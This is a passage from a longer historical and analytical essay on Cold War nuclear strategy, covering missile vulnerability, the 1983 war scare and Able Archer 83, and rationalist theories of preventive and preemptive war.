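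## 1970–1989: vulnerable missiles, missile defence and the Soviet fear of a first strike

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had closed the gap that had embarrassed Khrushchev. It had more land-based missiles than the United States and a growing fleet of missile submarines. Either country could absorb an attack and still destroy the other. Two technologies then seemed likely to upset this balance. Missiles with several accurate warheads might destroy most of the other side's missiles in their silos, and missile defences might stop the weakened retaliation. Many Americans feared in the late 1970s that they had fallen behind in accurate land-based missiles, and by the 1980s Soviet leaders feared that they were falling behind in accuracy, defence and computing.

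### Limiting defences to protect retaliation

Defending cities against missiles is most useful to the side that attacks first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country can shoot down 100 warheads. If its enemy launches a full force of 2,000, the defence makes little difference, because 1,900 still arrive. But if the country first destroys all but 150 of those warheads on the ground, the same defence stops two-thirds of the retaliation. An enemy that sees such a defence being built has reason to fear a first strike and, as McNamara had warned, to build more missiles.

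The United States and the Soviet Union tried to prevent this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which they signed in May 1972. It barred both from defending their whole territory but let each defend two small areas, with up to 100 interceptors in each area. In 1974 they reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its defence around Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota, but shut down the defence in 1976 after a few months of full operation. Both governments had in effect agreed to leave most of their people exposed, so that neither could hope to attack and then stop the retaliation.

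An interim agreement they signed the same day froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

### Two warheads for every silo

In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that could each send several warheads, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), to separate targets. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with larger missiles, and both sides' missiles became more accurate.

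Whether a warhead destroys a silo depends mainly on two distances. The lethal radius is how close the warhead must explode to destroy the silo. The median miss distance is the radius of the circle around the target within which half of warheads land. If r is the lethal radius divided by the median miss distance, the textbook formula for the chance of destroying the silo is 1 − 0.5^(r²).

When the two distances are equal, r is 1 and the chance of destroying the silo is 0.5, since half the warheads land close enough. If engineers halve the miss distance, r is 2, r² is 4, and the chance rises to about 0.94. If only 80 percent of missiles launch and fly without breaking down, it falls to 0.75. An attacker can raise it by aiming a second warhead, from a different missile, at the same silo. If the two succeed or fail independently, both fail only about 6 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25), so the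 attack destroys about 94 percent of the silos, leaving about 62 of 1,000.

| Lethal radius ÷ miss distance | Kill chance of one warhead that works | Kill chance at 80% reliability | Silos left of 1,000 after two warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.13 | about 760 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 360 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.75 | about 62 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.80 | about 41 |

Accuracy matters much more here than explosive power. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of a warhead's yield, so an attacker who wants to double r without better guidance needs a warhead eight times as powerful.

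Multiple warheads also reduced the number of missiles needed for such an attack. In a simple example, two countries have 100 missiles each, all in silos, and the figures in the table's third row apply. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys 75 of the enemy's missiles and has none left, while the enemy still has 25. If every missile has ten warheads, the attacker needs only 20 missiles to put two warheads on each silo. It destroys about 94 missiles and keeps 80 of its own, with 800 warheads, while the enemy has six missiles with 60. Ten warheads per missile therefore give a large advantage to whichever country fires first, even though their forces start out equal.

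In January 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, to recommend what to do about America's silos. The *Report of the President's Commission on Strategic Forces* (1983) compared the American and Soviet arsenals.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,047 | nearly 1,400 |
| Warheads on them | about 2,150 | more than 5,000 |
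| Missile submarines | 34 | 62 |
| Warheads on submarine missiles | about 5,000 | almost 2,000 |
| Strategic bombers | about 330 | about 150 |

The Soviet Union needed 2,094 warheads to aim two at each American silo, less than half the number its land-based missiles carried. The Scowcroft Commission concluded that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the silos. The American land-based force could not do the same to Soviet silos even if it fired every missile.

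No general could rely on the precision of this arithmetic. Nobody had fired hundreds of missiles at once, or fired any along the routes a real attack would take. If the miss distance were 50% larger in war than in tests, the attack that leaves 62 silos intact would leave about 190. The first explosion at a silo might also destroy the second warhead before it arrived, an effect engineers called "fratricide" and did not fully understand.

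### Why the silos were only part of the answer

The silos held only about 30 percent of American missile warheads. Even if just half the submarines were at sea when an attack came, they would carry some 2,500 warheads. Most were much smaller than the one-megaton weapons in McNamara's calculations, but there were far more of them. The Commission expected submarines in the open ocean to remain very difficult to find for a long time.

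The Soviet Union would also have had trouble destroying American bombers and silo missiles in one attack, so each force was safer than it would have been alone. Missiles from submarines near the American coast could reach the bomber bases quickly, but only land-based missiles were accurate enough to destroy silos, and they took about half an hour to arrive. If Soviet planners launched everything at once, the bomber bases would be hit more than 15 minutes before the silos, and a president could launch the silo missiles in the interval. If the planners delayed the submarine missiles so that all the missiles arrived together, most of the bombers on alert would escape, because they would take off as soon as American sensors detected the land-based missiles.

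A Soviet leader who ordered the attack would have destroyed most of one part of the American force, but enough of the rest would have survived to ruin his country. Accurate warheads therefore barely reduced F, the loss the Soviet Union would suffer after striking first.

### Nitze's window of vulnerability

Paul Nitze, whose team had written NSC 68, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976, and in the campaigns of a pressure group called the Committee on the Present Danger, that a president might not dare to use the American submarine missiles. In his scenario, the Soviet Union could attack the silos and bomber bases with part of its force and spare the cities. The submarine missiles would be too inaccurate to destroy the missiles the Soviet Union had kept in reserve, so the president could do little with them except attack Soviet cities. The Soviet reserve would then destroy American cities.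 Fearing that, the president might give in instead of retaliating. If both governments understood this beforehand, the Soviet Union could win a dispute without firing anything.

Nitze's argument resembles Kahn's case for superiority, but with the United States in the weaker position. It appealed to people who had once dismissed comparisons of strategic strength. As secretary of state in 1974, Henry Kissinger had described strategic superiority as meaningless, but by 1979 he thought that American superiority had been valuable and that the approaching Soviet superiority was a cause for concern (material collected by the National Institute for Public Policy, 2024).

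Opponents revived Brodie's point that such comparisons matter little once both sides can retaliate. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* associates this view with the political scientists Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser, who held that mutual vulnerability makes further nuclear competition pointless. Jervis used this argument against American strategy in his 1984 book *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*. If he was right, Nitze's scenario was implausible, because a Soviet leader would have to explode some 2,000 warheads on American soil, probably killing millions through fallout, and then stake his country on the president calmly deciding not to use thousands of surviving weapons. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*, rejects the idea of a window altogether, though he agrees that the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s was largely a reaction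 to the Soviet one.

*Notes and Comment* (1983), a column in *The New Yorker*, claimed that the Scowcroft Commission had in effect found that the window of vulnerability did not exist. The commissioners did think that silos and bombers together would remain reasonably safe for some years, perhaps until the end of the century. But they thought that the silos, considered alone, were already in danger, and they kept much of Nitze's political argument. They wrote that if the Soviet Union alone could destroy hardened military targets, the situation would be "extremely unstable over the long run", because Soviet leaders might feel able to threaten or begin a limited war in a crisis. So the Commission rejected the fear of a disarming strike but accepted a milder version of the fear of coercion. That fear is harder to test, and nobody has identified a dispute that the United States lost because its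 silos were vulnerable.

### Believers who wanted to build

People who believed in the window of vulnerability wanted new weapons and safer places to put them. Most of the argument was about MX, a missile of nearly 100 tons that could carry ten accurate warheads. President Jimmy Carter had planned to move 200 of them among 4,600 shelters in the western desert. An attacker who did not know which shelters were full would need at least 4,600 warheads to hit them all. But the Soviet Union could add warheads, perhaps at no greater cost than the United States could add shelters, and people who lived nearby objected to losing so much land. Reagan's officials then proposed packing 100 missiles into very strong silos built close together, so that the first warheads to explode would destroy those that followed. The plan depended on this effect, called fratricide, and on new construction methods that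 nobody had proved.

The Commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing silos and designing a single-warhead missile of about 15 tons, which the Air Force might carry on armoured vehicles. An attacker would have to use at least one warhead to destroy each of these small missiles, as in the first case of the example with 100 missiles. The plan would cost about 20 billion dollars over five years, 3 billion less than the closely packed silos. President Reagan endorsed it on 19 April (Reagan Library, 1983). The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983), a conservative response, praised the small missile most because a well-protected force of them would strengthen deterrence.

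Putting MX into the old silos was the weakest part of the plan. It would place 1,000 valuable warheads where 200 Soviet ones could destroy most of them, and it gave the United States a weapon better suited to striking first than to retaliating, the same fault Wohlstetter had found in the Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. The Commission replied that 1,000 warheads were too few to attack all the Soviet silos, and that cancelling MX would remove any Soviet reason to bargain. It noted that the Soviet Union had agreed to the ABM Treaty only after the United States had decided to build its own missile defence.

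None of these proposals involved attacking the Soviet Union before the window opened wider. Since the American land-based missiles could not destroy the Soviet silos, an American attack would have caused the disaster the proposals were meant to prevent. The United States could also afford to build the weapons needed to close the window, and expected to do so within a decade.

### What Soviet leaders saw

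Americans usually discussed their missile silos as possible targets of an attack. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes interviews in which former Soviet officials recalled that their high command had regarded the American missile fields as first-strike weapons. The officials also described a 1968 Defence Ministry study, which found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Soviet commanders believed they should do everything possible to avoid using nuclear weapons.

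In the early 1980s several American programmes together seemed to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, concludes from East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records that Soviet and allied officials feared MX and Trident D-5, an accurate new submarine missile, would destroy most Soviet missiles on the ground. They feared that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile-defence research programme that Reagan announced on 23 March 1983, would then stop the rest. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, later told his American counterpart that the threat from SDI was "clear almost to the point of being primitive".

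Gromyko's logic was the same as that behind the ABM Treaty, but the defence he feared did not exist. Reagan wrote in his diary that it might take twenty years or more to develop. Two weeks after his speech, the Scowcroft Commission reported that current technology offered no real promise of defending the United States against a massive attack in the twentieth century. Soviet leaders could not be sure this would remain true. The Soviet Union was behind in computing, which any such defence would depend on, so it was badly placed to copy the programme or judge how fast it would advance.

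Pershing II was a more immediate worry. The United States planned to put 108 of these accurate missiles in West Germany from late 1983, alongside slower cruise missiles in several European countries. Yurii Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, called the new weapons a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". The Pershings might have arrived in about ten minutes, and Soviet officials claimed that they could reach Moscow. There were too few to destroy the nearly 1,400 Soviet silos, but if they killed the leaders or cut their communications, the surviving missiles might never receive an order to fire. Getting that order through was the third of Wohlstetter's hurdles.

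Brendan Green and Austin Long argued in a 2017 article, *The MAD Who Wasn't There*, that Soviet leaders did not share Western theorists' confidence in mutual assured destruction and worried about whether their own second strike would remain secure. Green's *The Revolution that Failed* disputes the wider theory that Jervis and Waltz had defended. Green and Long's argument fits the Soviet reaction to SDI and explains why Soviet leaders spent heavily on mobile missiles and on systems for passing launch orders after an attack. But these were doubts about the future. According to Miles, officials of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact still accepted in 1983 that each side could destroy the other.

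### Watching for an attack

The KGB, the Soviet security service, responded with a programme called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB until 1982 and then led the Soviet Union, wanted warning of a surprise attack. The generation in power remembered the German invasion of 1941, which had caught the Soviet Union unprepared. In *Red Glare*, Long (2018) traces the exotic nuclear weapons that Russia unveiled in 2018 partly to that war.

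Officers were to look for signs that a government was preparing for nuclear war. These included unusually full car parks at official buildings, guests suddenly leaving a reception together, blood drives, the evacuation of museums, large transfers of money to Swiss banks and the mass slaughter of livestock. Most of these have innocent explanations, so a frightened service might easily misread them, producing false alarms like those in Schelling's model of reciprocal fear.

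RYaN also linked the fear of attack directly to falling behind. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a computer model, apparently part of the programme, that used 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors to help judge whether and when the United States might attack. It soon produced an estimate that by 1984 Soviet power would be only 45 percent of American power. This information probably came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. If he was right, the KGB was treating relative weakness as a reason to expect an American attack, though the model was not meant to calculate when the Soviet Union should attack.

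Probably no one relied on RYaN in 1983. Miles found that intelligence chiefs were still arguing about which indicators to include, and that they did not complete the list of 292 until 1986. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the East Germans that the central decisions had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". But the KGB had already sent preliminary instructions to some of its foreign stations in February, and officers could report alarming signs without a finished computer system.

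### Able Archer 83

The international situation worsened that autumn. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. On 26 September a new Soviet satellite system gave a warning of incoming American missiles, which the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged to be false. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons, and NATO responded with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes.

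Jones and colleagues list activities that might have looked like real preparations for war. Before the exercise, 170 flights under radio silence brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. Staff moved to alternative war headquarters and tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some crews taxied aircraft out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

#### The alarming interpretation

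The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, examined the episode in a secret report of February 1990, which was released in 2015. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. Its main conclusion, according to extracts published by the State Department, was that Soviet leaders saw the balance turning against them and thought an American first strike was becoming more likely, "perhaps under cover of a routine training exercise".

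The Board relied heavily on what Soviet forces had done. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions around the exercise, significantly more than in earlier years. They suspended nearly all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. They also moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. In East Germany, the Soviet air force ordered its fighter-bomber regiments to each keep one squadron armed and on 30-minute alert. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft would have been on alert. According to an American intelligence report from that December, an alert in another Soviet air army included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

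Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, knew only part of this at the time and advised his commander not to raise the real alert level. In 1989 he wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known the rest. The Board considered his decision fortunate but badly informed. It concluded that the United States might unintentionally have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and that at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or counterattack.

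#### The sceptical interpretation

American intelligence agencies had been much calmer. A CIA analysis from December 1983, also described by the National Security Archive, concluded that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon. In May 1984 the agencies jointly repeated this view, arguing that Soviet leaders would have alerted far more than selected air units if they had really expected an attack.

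Miles supports the agencies' view with Warsaw Pact sources. East German officers knew much of Able Archer's script in advance and told their superiors that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak report on the whole series of exercises spent barely more than a page on Able Archer. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no sign of preparations for war, and a Soviet general said his colleagues listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a genuine order.

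The political leaders seem to have paid no attention to the exercise. Soviet doctrine required the Politburo, the small committee that governed the country, to be involved in any preemptive strike. It met on 15 and 24 November and spent nearly all of its time on domestic matters. By contrast, it had called an emergency meeting in September about the Korean airliner. Andropov was seriously ill and away from the Kremlin, but his bodyguards remembered no urgent visits. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member close to him, said the exercise had never come up.

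#### How far apart they are

The two interpretations are partly about different people. The Board's strongest evidence concerns military units, which responded more actively than they had to earlier exercises, while Miles's concerns political leaders, who apparently did nothing. Air force commanders could have been frightened, or careful, without the Politburo discussing it.

The evidence on both sides is incomplete. Gordievsky is still the main source for the claim that KGB headquarters feared an attack under cover of the exercise, and he could not remember which day he had seen the crucial telegrams. Armed aircraft can be put on alert to retaliate as well as to strike first. On the other side, Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War had reason to present themselves as sensible, and the KGB's archives remain largely closed.

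Even the timetable is uncertain. Miles argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the scenario turned nuclear, so commanders relaxed just when a real attack would have been most likely. But according to the Board, the flying restrictions lasted until the 10th. Perroots thought the exercise had started on 3 November. Other accounts date it to 2 to 11 November, but Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) uses an Air Force report to reject those dates. Miles's evidence about the Politburo is more persuasive than his point about timing, and it makes the popular story that the world was within hours of nuclear war very unlikely. Genuine worry among some commanders is still a plausible explanation for the evidence of unusual military readiness.

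### Fear of the future without a plan to attack

Soviet leaders expected the balance of power to shift against them. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, judged in a memorandum reproduced by the State Department that they were very nervous about the next five to ten years but not very nervous about an immediate armed confrontation. He thought they were more worried about a decisive change in the military balance than about war itself. Matlock was inferring this from Washington, but Warsaw Pact records are consistent with his view. When the alliance's defence ministers met in 1983, they talked frankly about how the West was pulling ahead and did not discuss a NATO first strike.

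Miles quotes Andropov's clearest description of the danger, from a July 1981 conversation with the head of East Germany's secret police. Andropov said the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. They wanted superiority so that they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". Nitze had almost the same fear about the Soviet Union, and each side thought the other might soon be able to dictate terms.

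That fear could have given Soviet leaders a reason to attack before the balance got worse, but there is no known evidence that any of them proposed it. An attack in 1983 would have left thousands of warheads on American submarines, and Soviet commanders had understood for fifteen years that striking first would not save their country. Waiting gave them time to build mobile missiles and campaign against the Pershings, and the American programmes might fail.

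Under Gorbachev the Soviet Union increasingly tried to reduce the danger by negotiation. A 1987 treaty eliminated the Pershing IIs along with a larger number of Soviet missiles. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) followed in 1991, and *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that it was a victory for the American idea of strategic stability over the Soviet one and helped tip the nuclear balance towards the United States. If so, a superpower that was falling behind agreed to a worse position. Scholars dispute how far economic decline forced it to do so. Trachtenberg notes in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that William Wohlforth, who had stressed economic pressure, later suggested that Gorbachev broke less sharply with earlier policy than people commonly assume.

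The lag probably made the Soviet Union more nervous about being attacked, and so more ready to consider a preemptive strike if it thought an attack was coming. RYaN is evidence of the worry, even if it was too crude to guide decisions. Documents the Board reviewed also suggested that fear of a surprise attack would push Soviet leaders to consider preemption at the first sign of American preparations. Nobody can say how strong this effect was, but Petrov and his superiors dismissed a warning of incoming missiles within minutes, which they would not have done if they had expected an attack at any moment.

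Able Archer was also a weak test of whether fear would lead Soviet leaders to strike first. The two governments were not in a confrontation like those over Berlin or Cuba, and the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany only after the exercise ended. A serious crisis a year or two later, with those missiles in place and perhaps ten minutes to decide, would have been much better evidence of what Soviet leaders would do, but none occurred.

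## 1984–2026: what the theory and record of preventive war show

In the early 1980s each superpower feared that the other might soon be able to dictate terms, but neither attacked. In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states go to war because they hold an advantage they expect to lose.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". But Jack Levy, a political scientist who has studied declining powers since the 1980s, says in *Preventive War* that he can think of no war caused by the preventive motive alone.

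Taylor and Levy may both be largely right, because a motive can be common without being enough to cause a war. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growth enough to accept a serious risk of war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria punish Serbia. Declining states have often stayed at peace. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States let first the Soviet Union and then China build nuclear weapons.

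### Why a declining state might refuse a good deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some agreement to fighting. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100, that each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and that each would suffer losses worth 5 in that war. Fighting is then worth 45 to each. Any division that gives each more than 45 is better for both than war, so it is puzzling that they would ever fight.

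James Fearon's influential 1995 paper, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that a declining state may attack because its rival cannot bind itself to keep an agreement. No court or police force can make the rising state honour its promises. Once the rising state is stronger, it will gain by demanding more, and the declining state will have to give way or fight at worse odds.

In his model, two states divide something valuable over an endless series of periods. In each period, the rising state makes a demand, and the other state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on.

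The calculation for the declining state needs four quantities:

- q₁ is its chance of winning a war now.
- q₂ is its lower chance of winning in any later period.
- k is what a war would cost it, as a share of the value of owning everything in dispute for ever.
- d is the weight it gives to the future, so the present period counts for 1 − d of the total.

Fighting now is worth q₁ − k. From the second period on, the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves the declining state with exactly what a war would then be worth, q₂ − k. The most that the rising state can do to keep the peace is to give up everything in the first period. Peace is therefore worth at most (1 − d) + d(q₂ − k), and the declining state attacks if

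q₁ − k > (1 − d) + d(q₂ − k).

Suppose that the state's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.1, that d is 0.9 and that k is 0.05. Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.05, or 0.45. Peace is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145, so the state attacks. It would attack even if its rival later offered much better terms. If k is also 0.05 for the rival, the rival would concede a share of at most 0.15, which would make peace worth 0.235, still less than fighting.

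| Chance of winning now | Chance later | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Best value of peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.145 | Attack |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.46 | Accept |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.145 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Attack |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.10 | Accept |

A state is tempted to attack when it expects to fall behind, especially if it still has a good chance of winning. A small decline does not lead to war, because the rival can make up for it in advance with concessions. Weakness alone does not lead to an attack either. The state in the third row has only one chance in ten of winning, but it gains nothing by hurrying because it expects no further decline.

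In this model, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept". It need not expect an attack, and neither side misjudges the balance of power or the other's intentions. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over countries that needed its oil. Similarly, Russia might have avoided war in 1914 by promising never to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed that a stronger Russia would keep the promise.

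Fearon also describes two ways to avoid this problem. The rising state can limit its own strength or give its rival some of the gains, as European powers sometimes did when one of them acquired territory. Or, if the declining state could commit itself to fight later instead of giving way, the rising state would gain nothing from its new strength.

### When war costs more than the stakes

In the last row of the table, the cost of war to the declining state equals the value of holding everything in dispute for ever. Even certain victory would be worth nothing, and peace on the rival's terms is better. With these chances of winning, attacking is no longer worthwhile once the cost of war exceeds 0.4, and nuclear retaliation against cities would normally push the cost far above that.

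The result depends on peace having a minimum value, because a rival can take everything in dispute but no more. Fearon's published inequality assumes that war costs are low enough for this minimum not to matter. With a war cost of 1 and no minimum added, the inequality wrongly implies that the declining state attacks, because it allows the rising state to take more than is in dispute.

The floor is also the weak point in applying this reasoning to nuclear powers. If a government thinks its rival will one day be able to destroy or conquer it, peace may look nearly as bad as war. This fear raises C, the loss expected from peace, in the strike threshold, (F − C)/(S − C). The table shows the effect, with S, the loss from being struck first, still at 100.

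| Expected loss from peace, C | Threshold if the enemy can retaliate fully (F = 95) | Threshold if it can retaliate only weakly (F = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 0 |

The threshold reaches zero against a weakly armed enemy once leaders put the loss from peace at 40, but it is still 0.75 against a well-protected enemy when they put the loss at 80.

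C is an expected loss, so leaders should discount it for the chance that the danger never arrives. If they see a one-in-four chance that a lag will end in a loss of 80, C is only 20. For C to reach 90, they would have to be almost certain of near-destruction.

They should also ask whether an attack would remove the danger. Suppose C is 20 and an attack on the weakly armed enemy has only an even chance of stopping its progress. Half of the future loss then remains after the attack, which raises F from 40 to 50 and the threshold from 0.25 to about 0.38, almost what it was before the lag was included.

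Fearon treated preemption in the same way. He compared a state's chance of winning if it strikes first with its chance if it strikes second, and showed that no peaceful agreement can hold if the gap exceeds the two sides' combined war costs. If either side has a 0.8 chance of winning when it strikes first and 0.2 when it strikes second, the gap is 0.6, so costs of 0.1 each, or 0.2 in total, are too low to keep the peace. If costs are 0.5 each, an agreement can hold however great the advantage of surprise, because the gap can never exceed 1.

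This protection disappears if both sides' forces are vulnerable to a disarming strike, which would also cut the attacker's costs. If the gap is 0.9 and the attacker's costs are 0.05, whichever side attacks, each side would have reason to strike first.

Fearon doubted that any war had started purely because of the advantage of attacking first. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought that this advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer agreements that both sides would keep. Robert Powell had argued in 1989 that Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack does not build up between rational adversaries, which fits Schelling's own first model.

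In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traced preventive and preemptive wars to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift of power. In a preventive war the state expects the shift over years, and in a preemptive one it expects the enemy's first strike to cause it. Powell also argued that, even without such a shift, a state may prefer one expensive attempt to remove a threat over paying every year, indefinitely, for enough forces to deter it. Eisenhower had worried about this possibility in 1953. The argument is much weaker if removing the threat means accepting nuclear retaliation.

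### Which declines are dangerous

Levy argues that the preventive motive should be stronger when a state expects its decline to be large, fast and permanent, and when the rival seems likely to exploit its new strength. A fast decline leaves less time to build weapons or find allies, and leaders may take its speed as a sign of how far it will go. A shift that takes a rival across an important threshold, above all acquiring nuclear weapons, can provoke an attack even if the rival will still be weaker overall.

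Other conditions discourage preventive war. In the mid-1930s British leaders expected Germany's military advantage to be temporary, which gave them a reason to wait. A state that can rearm has less need to fight, and an attack may not be worth the risk if the enemy can repair the damage within a few years. Bismarck thought preventive war was "like suicide for fear of death". That was an exaggeration when great powers could survive a war with each other, but it is almost literally true of an attack on a state with a secure second-strike capability.

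Dale Copeland's theory of declining powers, published in 2000, implies that a declining great power is more likely to start a war when there is only one other great power. It then has little prospect of finding an ally strong enough to protect it later, and less reason to worry that a war will leave it exposed to a third power. By this reasoning, the Cold War should have been especially dangerous, yet it ended without a preventive attack by either superpower. The threat of nuclear retaliation is an obvious explanation, at least after the early 1950s.

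Copeland and Levy both regard Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as preventive, although RAND classed it as opportunistic aggression. Levy considers the case important because weaker states usually expect to lose, and so rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose lead is growing. Japanese leaders thought trade restrictions would slowly starve their country of resources, and saw a desperate war as the lesser evil. The case is the best historical support for the fear that a lagging power might risk war. But the United States in 1941 could not have destroyed Japan's cities within hours, and Japanese leaders could hope a long war would end in compromise.

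Japan had taken a similar gamble in 1904, when it attacked Russia. The Russians were about to complete a railway across Siberia that would let them send far more troops to East Asia, and they were enlarging their Pacific fleet and fortifying Port Arthur. Fearon notes that the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately, and Japan went on to win the war.

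Political systems may also matter. Randall Schweller claims in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that leaders of declining authoritarian states have preferred preventive war, but that no democracy has started one against a rising challenger. Levy considers this too strong, but accepts that democracies may be more constrained, partly because elected leaders face the consequences of a war themselves and can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors.

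In 1973, Brodie wrote that it was very unusual for politicians to gamble everything for a speculative long-term gain. Levy replies that people in psychological experiments take more risks when they face losses than when they stand to gain. Leaders of a declining state usually see their position as a loss, so they may be more willing to gamble than Brodie expected.

None of this work deals much with technology in particular. Levy wrote that researchers had not explored whether declining states worry most about an enemy's armed forces, economy, population or technological breakthroughs. German leaders in 1914 were worried about the army Russia would have by 1917, while Japanese leaders in 1941 were more worried about resources and American industry. Statistical studies usually measure power by factors such as the size of armies, populations and economies, so they miss a breakthrough that changes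 the balance before those figures change.

### What suspicion adds

In Fearon's model, states see the power shift coming and know how large it will be. Debs and Monteiro (2014) changed this assumption in *Known Unknowns*. They point out that most large, rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in weapons, which a rival may or may not be able to see. If the rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack discourages the state from investing, and peace holds. If the state can invest in secret, it may hope to finish before the rival notices. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence of an investment.

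Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would suffer 60 units of harm from a rival's finished weapon, and 12 from launching a preventive attack that was certain to work. Attacking is the better choice if the chance that the rival is building the weapon is above 20 percent. The state first puts the chance at 40 percent, then sends inspectors, who find nothing. If inspectors miss half of all secret programmes, the chance falls only to 25 percent, and the state still attacks. If they miss one in ten, it falls to about 6 percent, and the state does not attack.

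If the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons, the attacker might lose 95 from the same attack. No amount of suspicion would then justify attacking, because the attacker would lose only 60 even if the target finished its weapon. Secrecy is therefore most dangerous for a state that does not yet have a secure deterrent. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it feared a nuclear programme that no longer existed.

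Another kind of uncertainty, about where the balance of power is heading, can make war less likely. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and they keep revising those estimates. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than models with perfect foresight predict. A government that is unsure how far it will decline has less reason to accept the certain losses of war now. In Debs and Monteiro's model, states are instead uncertain about what a rival is secretly doing. A new strategic technology usually creates both kinds of uncertainty, so the theory does not predict whether uncertainty will make an attack more likely.

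In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argued that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute became a war can be like explaining why a coin landed heads. If he is right, researchers can use the theory to identify situations in which a preventive war is possible, but not to predict which of them will end in one.

### Counting preventive and preemptive wars

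In a 1995 article, Dan Reiter, another political scientist, examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classed only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure by counting both types together. It classes 19 to 33 percent of 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars as preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 percent, or about 23 wars. The share rose from 15–18 percent in 1815–1900 to 30–39 percent after 1945.

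The two counts cover different sets of wars, but together they suggest that prevention has been much more common than preemption. Neither figure is firm. The range from 19 to 33 percent, or about 15 to 26 wars, comes entirely from different rules about what counts. Someone who followed Taylor would count nearly every great-power war of his period, while Levy might exclude many of them.

Counting wars also cannot show how dangerous decline is, because it leaves out the declining states that stayed at peace. If 23 wars began with a preventive or preemptive motive, and a hypothetical 230 other states faced a similar danger but did nothing, the risk in each case was about 9 percent. If only 23 others did nothing, it was 50 percent. There is no agreed list of the peaceful cases, and the oldest may have left few records.

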